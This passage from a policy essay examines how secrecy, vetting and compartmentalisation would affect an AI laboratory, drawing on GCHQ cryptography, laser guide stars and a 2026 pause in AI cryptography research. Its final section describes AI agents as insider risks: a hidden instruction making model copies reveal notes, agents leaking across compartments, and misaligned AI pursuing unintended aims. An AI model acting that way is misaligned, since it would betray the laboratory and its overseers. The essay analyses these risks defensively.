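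Like the mice, model weights are expensive to make and useful for experiments their makers never planned. They are even easier to share because a copy costs almost nothing. But unlike the mice, stolen weights could help a rival state attack computer networks, so the biologists' gain from openness does not settle whether a laboratory should release its weights.

Outsiders also need equipment to follow up on a result. A university can test a new way to filter data on a small model but cannot repeat the largest training runs, so the laboratory would lose less outside help by keeping secret the methods that matter only at that scale. It could also use its own AI to replace some of that help. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model to find two new attacks on encryption methods, work that specialists would once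 have done. But many copies of one model may miss the same things, so they would be a weaker check than independent groups.

Today's AI companies have progressed quickly despite hiding their best methods. But their secrets spread when staff change employers, so each company gets some benefit from its rivals' research. MAGIC's non-compete clauses would block this exchange too.

### Britain's secret discovery of public-key cryptography

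Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second, private key that decrypts it. James Ellis, of the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, showed in a secret report of January 1970 that this was possible in principle, but GCHQ still needed a mathematical function that would make it work. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined, found one in November 1973 after about an evening's thought. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

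American academics made the same discoveries independently. The table compares the dates for these discoveries and for laser guide stars, a technique for sharpening telescope images.

| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Gap | Government released its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | 1997 |
| Practical method, now called RSA | 1973 | 1977 | Over 3 years | 1997 |
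| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years | 1997 |
| Laser guide stars | 1981–82 | 1985 | 3 to 4 years | 1991 |

GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's idea to a practical method. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in November 1976, and by April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had worked out RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's method. Luck may explain some of the difference, but Cocks's quick success suggests that GCHQ was slow mainly because the right person had not heard of the problem. Publication let far more people hear of it.

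Nobody seems to have estimated the harm done by the delay. GCHQ's mathematicians went without credit for more than two decades, and Ellis died in November 1997, a few weeks before the agency released the story. The public probably lost little, because most people had no use for the technique until online shopping began in the 1990s. The loss would have been much larger if nobody outside GCHQ had made the discovery and the agency had still waited until 1997.

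### Laser guide stars

Moving air blurs the view from ground-based telescopes. Adaptive optics corrects the blur by bending a mirror many times a second, but it needs a bright star near the target to measure the distortion, and most of the sky has none. A laser can create an artificial star by lighting up air molecules or a layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometres up. Scientists working for the US military proposed the method in 1981 and 1982, and Robert Fugate's group tested it in New Mexico in 1983. The Pentagon wanted sharper pictures of satellites and a way to aim laser beams through the atmosphere.

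The French astronomers Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie published the same idea in 1985 without knowing of the American work. In 1987 Laird Thompson and Chester Gardner reported making an artificial star above Hawaii. The military released much of its research in May 1991, so for about six years astronomers had been developing a technique that the government had already tested.

Secrecy delayed astronomy by at most those six years, and probably by less, because astronomers also needed money, powerful lasers and fast computers. The Keck Observatory in Hawaii, which has two of the world's largest telescopes, began regular scientific work with a laser guide star only in 2004, 13 years after the release. There is no reliable estimate of how much money was spent repeating the military's experiments.

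### The 2026 pause in AI cryptography research

In 2026 AI companies faced a similar restriction on work they had started themselves. In July Anthropic could still publish two attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that by then the leading companies had begun private talks with the government about progress that was faster than they had expected. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, then asked for a pause.

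The fullest account is a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had almost stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), The New York Times had reported that the agency wanted any further work left to a small team in close contact with it; such a team would be a compartment inside a private company.

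On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards.

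The NSA is considering rules that would outlast the pause. According to the Reuters report, people in the AI industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see significant findings first. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The United States often requires clearances for secret government work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

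The proposed clearances could cause a longer delay than the pause has so far, because defence contractors' staff wait eight months for a Top Secret clearance. Some cryptographers already hold one, and others might get temporary access. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it, much as the June export order kept Anthropic's foreign staff from its newest models.

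One source estimated that the pause set research at Anthropic back by nearly two months. This is the closest the recent record comes to a measured delay, but it covers one subject at one company and rests on one unnamed person. It also measures time rather than lost results. Anthropic released its lattice papers during the pause, so finished work could still be published, and researchers could presumably turn to other problems.

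Secrecy also left outside experts guessing. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as far as he understands, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the two main methods of web encryption were affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that the discovery might concern one common type, 256-bit elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush to replace their encryption and break important systems.

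### Reasons to withhold the findings

If a company published a practical way to break common encryption, criminals and foreign governments could use it immediately, while banks, hospitals and ministries might need years to replace the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the change to post-quantum encryption to the first half of 2027. Even a few months of secrecy could let defenders fix their most important systems first.

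A pause goes further than withholding because it stops researchers from making the discovery. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work, and a pause leaves no new results to steal. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that the halt could gain between a few months and a year or two. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide how this research proceeds.

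Supporters of secrecy can also point to early atomic research. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbed few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe later got a worse result, probably because his graphite was impure, and the German programme relied on scarce heavy water instead. Had Fermi published, the Germans might have noticed the error. Historians disagree about how much his silence mattered, since some German scientists suspected impurities and the army thought very pure graphite too expensive. But the case shows that secrecy can be an advantage when it keeps an enemy from discovering its mistakes.

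### Whether others will find them anyway

The argument against closing off exchange is that mathematics is hard to keep secret, because others can discover the same fact independently. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts careful disclosure of dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research itself. A company that finds a weakness can warn the people who need to replace their systems without publishing it, but only if it keeps looking for weaknesses. Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the distinction between limiting disclosure and slowing research does not depend on that interest.

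How long a pause can help depends on how far behind competitors are, and estimates vary widely. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If Chinese researchers were pursuing the same problems at the same pace, a two-month pause would use up two-thirds of that lead. Mowshowitz expects Chinese models to need about 12 months to make the same discoveries, in which case the pause would use up a sixth of the lead. No public evidence shows whether any Chinese laboratory has been looking for these weaknesses.

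General progress in AI makes a long pause riskier. Each new model would be better at finding weaknesses, even if its maker never used it to look for them, so the companies would know less and less about what their own models could break. Anthropic and OpenAI give this as one reason for testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release. Mowshowitz adds that anyone who stole a model's weights could use them to do the forbidden research.

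AI also makes it easier to infer secret information from a small leak. In November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, who had received a briefing on Anthropic's lattice results, posted a hash of the unreleased paper's title. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. It does not reveal the text, but anyone can use it to check a guess. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. This revealed only the title, not the method, but a rival can learn from a title which problem is worth attacking.

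The two older cases also favour the view that others will rediscover a secret, but they are a biased sample. Historians can measure the gap between secret and open discovery only when an outsider makes the same discovery and the government later admits having made it first. Discoveries that nobody has repeated may still be secret. Rediscovery in the two cases took between two and six years, which could be a useful delay if defenders needed only one year.

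A secret about training large models might last longer than one about mathematics. Diffie and Hellman needed little equipment, but a group trying to rediscover MAGIC's methods might need training runs that the ban forbids. Belfield's partnership would at first have lawful rivals, which would probably find its methods sooner than outsiders would find MAGIC's.

A joint laboratory would also have to decide which government learned of a dangerous finding first. A weakness in widely used encryption would threaten every member's secrets, but it would help each member read the others' messages. If the host's intelligence agency got the first look, as the NSA wants from American companies, the other members would have to trust it not to exploit the weakness before telling them. If all the members' agencies learned of it at the same time, each could start using it against the others, and a leak from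 any of them could reveal it to everyone else.

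## Ways to secure a laboratory at lower cost

Security harms hiring and slows research most when a laboratory applies its strictest rules to everyone. Several proposals would limit those rules to fewer people, less of the work or a shorter time. Others would compensate researchers for what they lose under the rules, or use AI to do some researchers' work.

### Matching the checks to the job

Graded vetting means checking people more thoroughly if their access would make more harm possible. Investigators might spend months on someone who could copy the model weights, but only days on a recruiter.

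American companies that handle export-controlled technology already use technology control plans to limit who may see what. In these plans, the Commerce Department looks for commitment from managers, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

Khawam and Schnabel, writing for Just Security, propose adapting these plans to AI companies. In other industries, a company can record who opened which file. Khawam and Schnabel want AI companies to record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that no file contains. A Just Security article on model outputs gives the example of code for a missile guidance system.

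One proposal is to vet employees in three tiers. For most, the laboratory would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on official lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also answer questions about their travel, business and contacts in certain countries. The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would be judged by the criteria that American officials use for security clearances, and would also complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting.

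Tiered vetting could greatly reduce the number of candidates a laboratory loses to delay. Suppose a laboratory has 500 candidates, of whom 400 wait two weeks, 80 wait two months and 20 in the top tier wait eight months, for an average of about a month. If 10 per cent of those still waiting took another job each month, the laboratory would keep 91 per cent of its candidates, compared with 43 per cent if everyone waited eight months. But it would still lose more than half of the top tier, who might be the hardest to replace.

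The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.), written for the top level on RAND's security scale, divides jobs into five sensitivity levels. Every employee would fill in a private version of the American government's clearance form. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and every 13 months for the most sensitive.

| Sensitivity level | What the employee accepts |
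|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Non-disclosure agreement; periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| 3 | Also reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel, and a second person's approval for critical operations |
| 5 | Also special rules for custodians of the weights, intensive monitoring and restrictions after leaving |

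Graded vetting saves less than the table suggests. All access points to the protected network, where the company develops its models, must be inside "Red Zones". Two authorised people must always be present in these areas, and only level 5 staff may enter without an escort, so even a level 4 researcher would need a level 5 colleague there the whole time. If each escort could watch four researchers and did no other work, a fifth of the people in the room would do no research. Graded vetting would therefore help most if much of the research could happen outside the protected network.

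It also leaves the risk that someone's access will grow after the checks, as A. Q. Khan's did in the Netherlands. Thiergart and colleagues propose that the company review the level of every job each year and vet people again when they move to a higher one. This would cover people who are promoted, but not those who see a restricted document because a colleague shares it as a favour.

### What employers can find out

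A company can learn only a limited amount about a recruit. Lyons (2026), a former CIA officer who now helps companies guard against espionage, explains in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that an American technology company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. No law requires the employee to disclose it. Thiergart and colleagues also call private vetting inherently limited, and leave open whether a company could reach the top security level without government help.

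Employment law is another obstacle. Most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California. There, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Lyons objects that companies should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. A spy who read it would learn what the investigators had noticed. But an innocent candidate could use the same right to correct a mistake, such as being confused with someone of the same name. The SL5 draft also leaves open whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring it requires.

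The government could do the most sensitive checks itself. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued about a week before the June directive against Anthropic, the White House told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form security partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, or by early October. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting, but don't have to. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the secret information and send the company only a recommendation about access. They also propose that Congress override state procedures for a few sensitive AI jobs and leave other employees' protections unchanged.

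In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that two federal agencies design a screening process for AI staff that accounts for how quickly companies need to hire. Nevo accepts that this may require exemptions from employment law and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Under the commission's rules, the private operators of nuclear power plants investigate workers before letting them into protected areas unescorted, and can use FBI criminal records to do so.

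These arrangements would make the checks more thorough but harder to challenge. A company would rarely ignore a government warning, even one given without reasons. A rejected researcher born in China could not tell whether officials had found evidence against them or had simply objected to their background. After the Wen Ho Lee case, many scientists would suspect it was the background.

A joint laboratory would be better placed than a company to vet staff, because its member governments could search their own records. Its founding treaty could also exempt it from local employment law, as agreements with host states often do for international organisations. Staff would then need somewhere else to appeal. CERN's employees can take disputes to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization, and a joint laboratory could create a similar body whose judges were allowed to read secret files.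 The laboratory would still have to decide what counts as an equal check on people from different countries, a question the SL5 draft lists as unresolved.

### Strict rules for a small part of the work

Nevo told AI Frontiers that the highest security level would not require everyone to work in a sealed facility, because most work at an AI laboratory needs no direct access to the full frontier model's weights. Many researchers could use small models or query the large one through an interface.

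Engineers can make a model's weights harder to copy by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. A two-terabyte model would take almost eight months to pass through a connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second, while a page of text would take a fraction of a second. The SL5 draft calls for a physical limit of this kind, which would still work if an attacker took control of the software.

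A laboratory keeps more of its research speed when less of its work has to follow the strict rules. If a share *s* of the work takes *k* times as long and the rest is unaffected, overall speed falls to 1 / (1 + *s*(*k* − 1)) of its former level. If secure work takes twice as long and makes up 20 per cent of the total, the laboratory keeps 1 / 1.2, or about 83 per cent, of its speed, compared with 50 per cent if all the work is secure.

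| Share of work under strict rules | Speed if secure work takes 1.5 times as long | Twice as long | Three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| 20% | 91% | 83% | 71% |
| 50% | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 100% | 67% | 50% | 33% |

The formula assumes that the tasks are done one after another. If a secure team and an open team work in parallel and each needs a month, doubling the secure team's time makes the whole project take two months, even if that team is small. If the secure team would otherwise have finished well before the open team, the extra time may not delay the project.

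Some research can't easily be moved out of the secure part of the laboratory. The SL5 draft requires large models to be trained, run, adjusted and studied internally in isolated areas called weight enclaves. Researchers can't write and run code interactively there, because every program must first pass tests and receive a digital signature. Researchers who study a model's internal workings usually look at one result, change a line of code and look again. If each change needed approval, a morning's work could take weeks, which would add to the burden on MAGIC's safety researchers.

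The main objection is that this approach gives much less protection to research methods, which staff carry in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for methods than for weights, and doubt that an organisation can rely on protecting "just a few crown jewels". This weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that only dozens of people need the details of a breakthrough, because even if that is true, many others could learn them in casual conversation.

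A laboratory could accept some of that risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level four and its methods at level two. The light rules at level two would let its researchers talk fairly freely and work without a government clearance, but a capable spy agency would probably learn how they trained the model. That might be a reasonable choice for Belfield's partnership if its lead over rivals was already short. It would suit MAGIC less well, because outsiders could use stolen methods to train stronger models without exceeding MAGIC's limit on computation.

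### Open work during the wait and outside the secure core

New staff can work on unclassified projects while officials consider their clearance, as many scientists at the weapons laboratories do. Clearance takes just as long, but the laboratory gets some work from recruits in the meantime. If their open work is worth half as much as secret work, an eight-month wait still yields the equivalent of four months of secret work. Recruits also have a salary and colleagues, so they have less reason to take another job. If the share leaving each month fell from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, 85 per cent would still be there after eight months instead of 43 per cent.

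The SL5 draft allows provisional access during vetting if the company adds other controls to compensate. The laboratory could, for example, let a new researcher query a protected model under supervision but not see its training code. Anyone who later failed the checks would have to leave, after months among the staff, knowing who worked on what and perhaps who was unhappy. A spy agency could use that knowledge to choose targets. Officials might also find it harder to reject a recruit whom a manager already depended on.

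Some teams could stay outside the secure core permanently. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests this for a team that would develop ways to check whether states were obeying an agreement to limit AI. Its members might study how to detect a secret training run from its electricity use or find undeclared data centres from a distance. They could do much of this without access to the most advanced models, so they would need less strict clearances and could work with foreign laboratories more easily.

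Verification would be central to MAGIC, which depends on an enforced ban. Researchers who wanted to publish, or whose nationality ruled them out of the core, could still do important work on verification. But some of their results could be harmful, since a state that knew exactly how inspectors looked for hidden data centres could design one to escape detection. The open teams might also attract the researchers the core most needed, because people who could publish, keep their phones and go home at night might never apply to work in the core.

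The founders could also vet people before the laboratory needs them. Nevo proposes faster clearances for key staff in the AI industry, so that the government can share warnings about threats with them. NSPM-11 directs officials to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help federal agencies when needed. A joint laboratory could recruit quickly from such a reserve if its members already had clearances, though the memorandum does not specify that they would receive them in advance.

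Early vetting matters because governments may tighten security suddenly. The SL5 task force wants companies to be able to reach the top security level within six months of deciding to. If vetting took about eight months, as an American contractor's clearance does, a company would have to start vetting before it decided, in order to meet that target. Some people would then give up their privacy to be vetted for access they never needed.

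### Journals, conferences and prizes inside the fence

Secret organisations have long tried to give their scientists some of the benefits of publishing. The NSA started a classified technical journal in 1956 and later merged it with another internal periodical to form *Cryptologic Quarterly*. The American weapons laboratories hold classified conferences, including one for people who write the software that simulates nuclear explosions.

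An internal journal would help the joint laboratory's research and morale. Reviewers could find mistakes before other groups built on them, and papers about failed experiments could stop people from repeating them. Authors would also get credit from colleagues who understood the work. The journal would need only a few editors and some of the researchers' time, so it could be one of the cheapest remedies.

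An internal journal would only partly make up for the lack of a public reputation. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Livermore's weapons scientists in the 1980s and 1990s, found that their standing spread largely by word of mouth and that much of their knowledge was never written down. A physicist could be famous inside the laboratory but unknown outside it. The journal would mainly serve one of the motives that Sauermann and Roach identified, the wish for recognition. Nobody seems to have measured how much it would reduce the pay premium for secrecy.

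Public prizes can build a researcher's reputation outside the laboratory without revealing the work. In 2003 the US government gave its Enrico Fermi Award to Seymour Sack, a Livermore weapons designer, along with John Bahcall and Raymond Davis, who had studied particles from the Sun and published their work openly. Only people with a clearance could read most of Sack's papers, but a future employer could still take the award as evidence that experts admired his work. Few people win such prizes, though, so they would do little to help an ordinary researcher with a five-year gap in their publications.

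Delayed publication could help many more people, if the delay were short. In the 1960s, Oscar Rothaus, a mathematician at an institute that did research for the NSA, wrote about "bent functions", which are useful in designing ciphers. He published the work in 1976, and mathematicians still credit him with the idea. Clifford Cocks waited much longer for recognition. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, who later found the same encryption method independently, won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for 2002. The Royal Society elected Cocks a fellow only in 2015, 42 years after his discovery at GCHQ.

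Under American rules, most secret documents become public automatically only after 25 years, which is most of a career. A joint laboratory could instead release each paper after 18 months unless a panel voted to extend the delay. A researcher who left after five years could then show an employer work from the first three and a half years. Making release the default would reverse the American rule for secret patents in the Second World War, under which secrecy continued by default.

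After eighteen months, many training methods are worth much less to a leading rival, but slower groups could still use them. To protect its limit on training runs, MAGIC would also have to withhold methods that save computation, but it could release safety research much more freely.

An internal journal would also weaken the compartments. If all 500 researchers could read it, a single spy would receive a clear, edited summary of the laboratory's best ideas. A separate journal for each compartment of 50 people would be safer, but most of its readers would already know about the work it described. Groves faced a similar choice over the Los Alamos colloquium.

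### AI agents in place of cleared staff

A laboratory that used AI agents for much of its research would need to clear fewer people. Nevo notes that in 2025 Google and Microsoft said AI wrote as much as 30 per cent of their code, and at the leading AI companies it now writes most of the code. Research also involves choosing experiments and judging results, but agents are taking on more of that work too. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a company close to automating AI research completely. They note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself.

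If AI agents let 100 researchers do the work of 500, a laboratory that had hired 100 people a year would need to hire only 20. With a 243-day wait for vetting, about 13 recruits would be waiting at any time instead of 67. If one person in 2,000 were a spy, the chance that the laboratory employed at least one would fall from 22 per cent to about 5 per cent.

The gain in security could be much smaller, because each researcher would direct more of the work. If each saw five times as much as before, one spy could do five times the damage, so a fifth as many spies would cause the same expected loss.

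The agents would also be insiders. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* points out that the US government's definition of insider risk includes unwitting harm, so an agent could qualify without hostile intent. It needs only authorised access, which AI models increasingly have. OpenAI paused its use of one of its own models in 2026, which shows that such a problem can interrupt research. Under the SL5 draft, agents would run their experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. But the draft does not yet include measures specifically for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

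Unlike human researchers, copies of one AI model all have the same weaknesses. If an attacker found a hidden instruction that made one copy reveal its notes, the same instruction would probably work on the others. The laboratory could use several models, but it would then have to test and secure each one.

Agents could also carry information between compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access might reveal one group's work to a user from another. A separate assistant for each compartment would reduce this risk, but it could not tell researchers that another group had already tried their idea. An assistant with access to everything could tell them this without explaining why the idea had failed, but someone who asked about hundreds of ideas could still work out what the other group was doing.

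As with waits for approval, delays to the remaining people would matter more as the agents became faster. Suppose people account for a tenth of the time in a research cycle, and agents begin doing the rest ten times faster. The cycle now takes 19 per cent of its former time (0.1 + 0.09), and people account for more than half of that. If security rules then double the time the human part takes, the cycle grows to 29 per cent of its original length, and the laboratory works at only 66 per cent of the speed it had before the rules. Without the faster agents, the same rules would have left it at 91 per cent.

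Mistakes in hiring would also do more harm. With 100 researchers instead of 500, each person's judgement would guide five times as many experiments, so losing an unusually good candidate because of nationality or a publication ban would matter more. One resignation could leave nobody who understood part of the work well enough to check the agents' results, and a replacement might need eight months to get a clearance. Foreign intelligence services would have fewer people to target and more reason to pursue each of them. Nevo expects that staff who could undermine a critical system's security on their own may eventually need special protection. This would be easier to provide for 100 people than for 500, but it would be one more intrusion into their lives.
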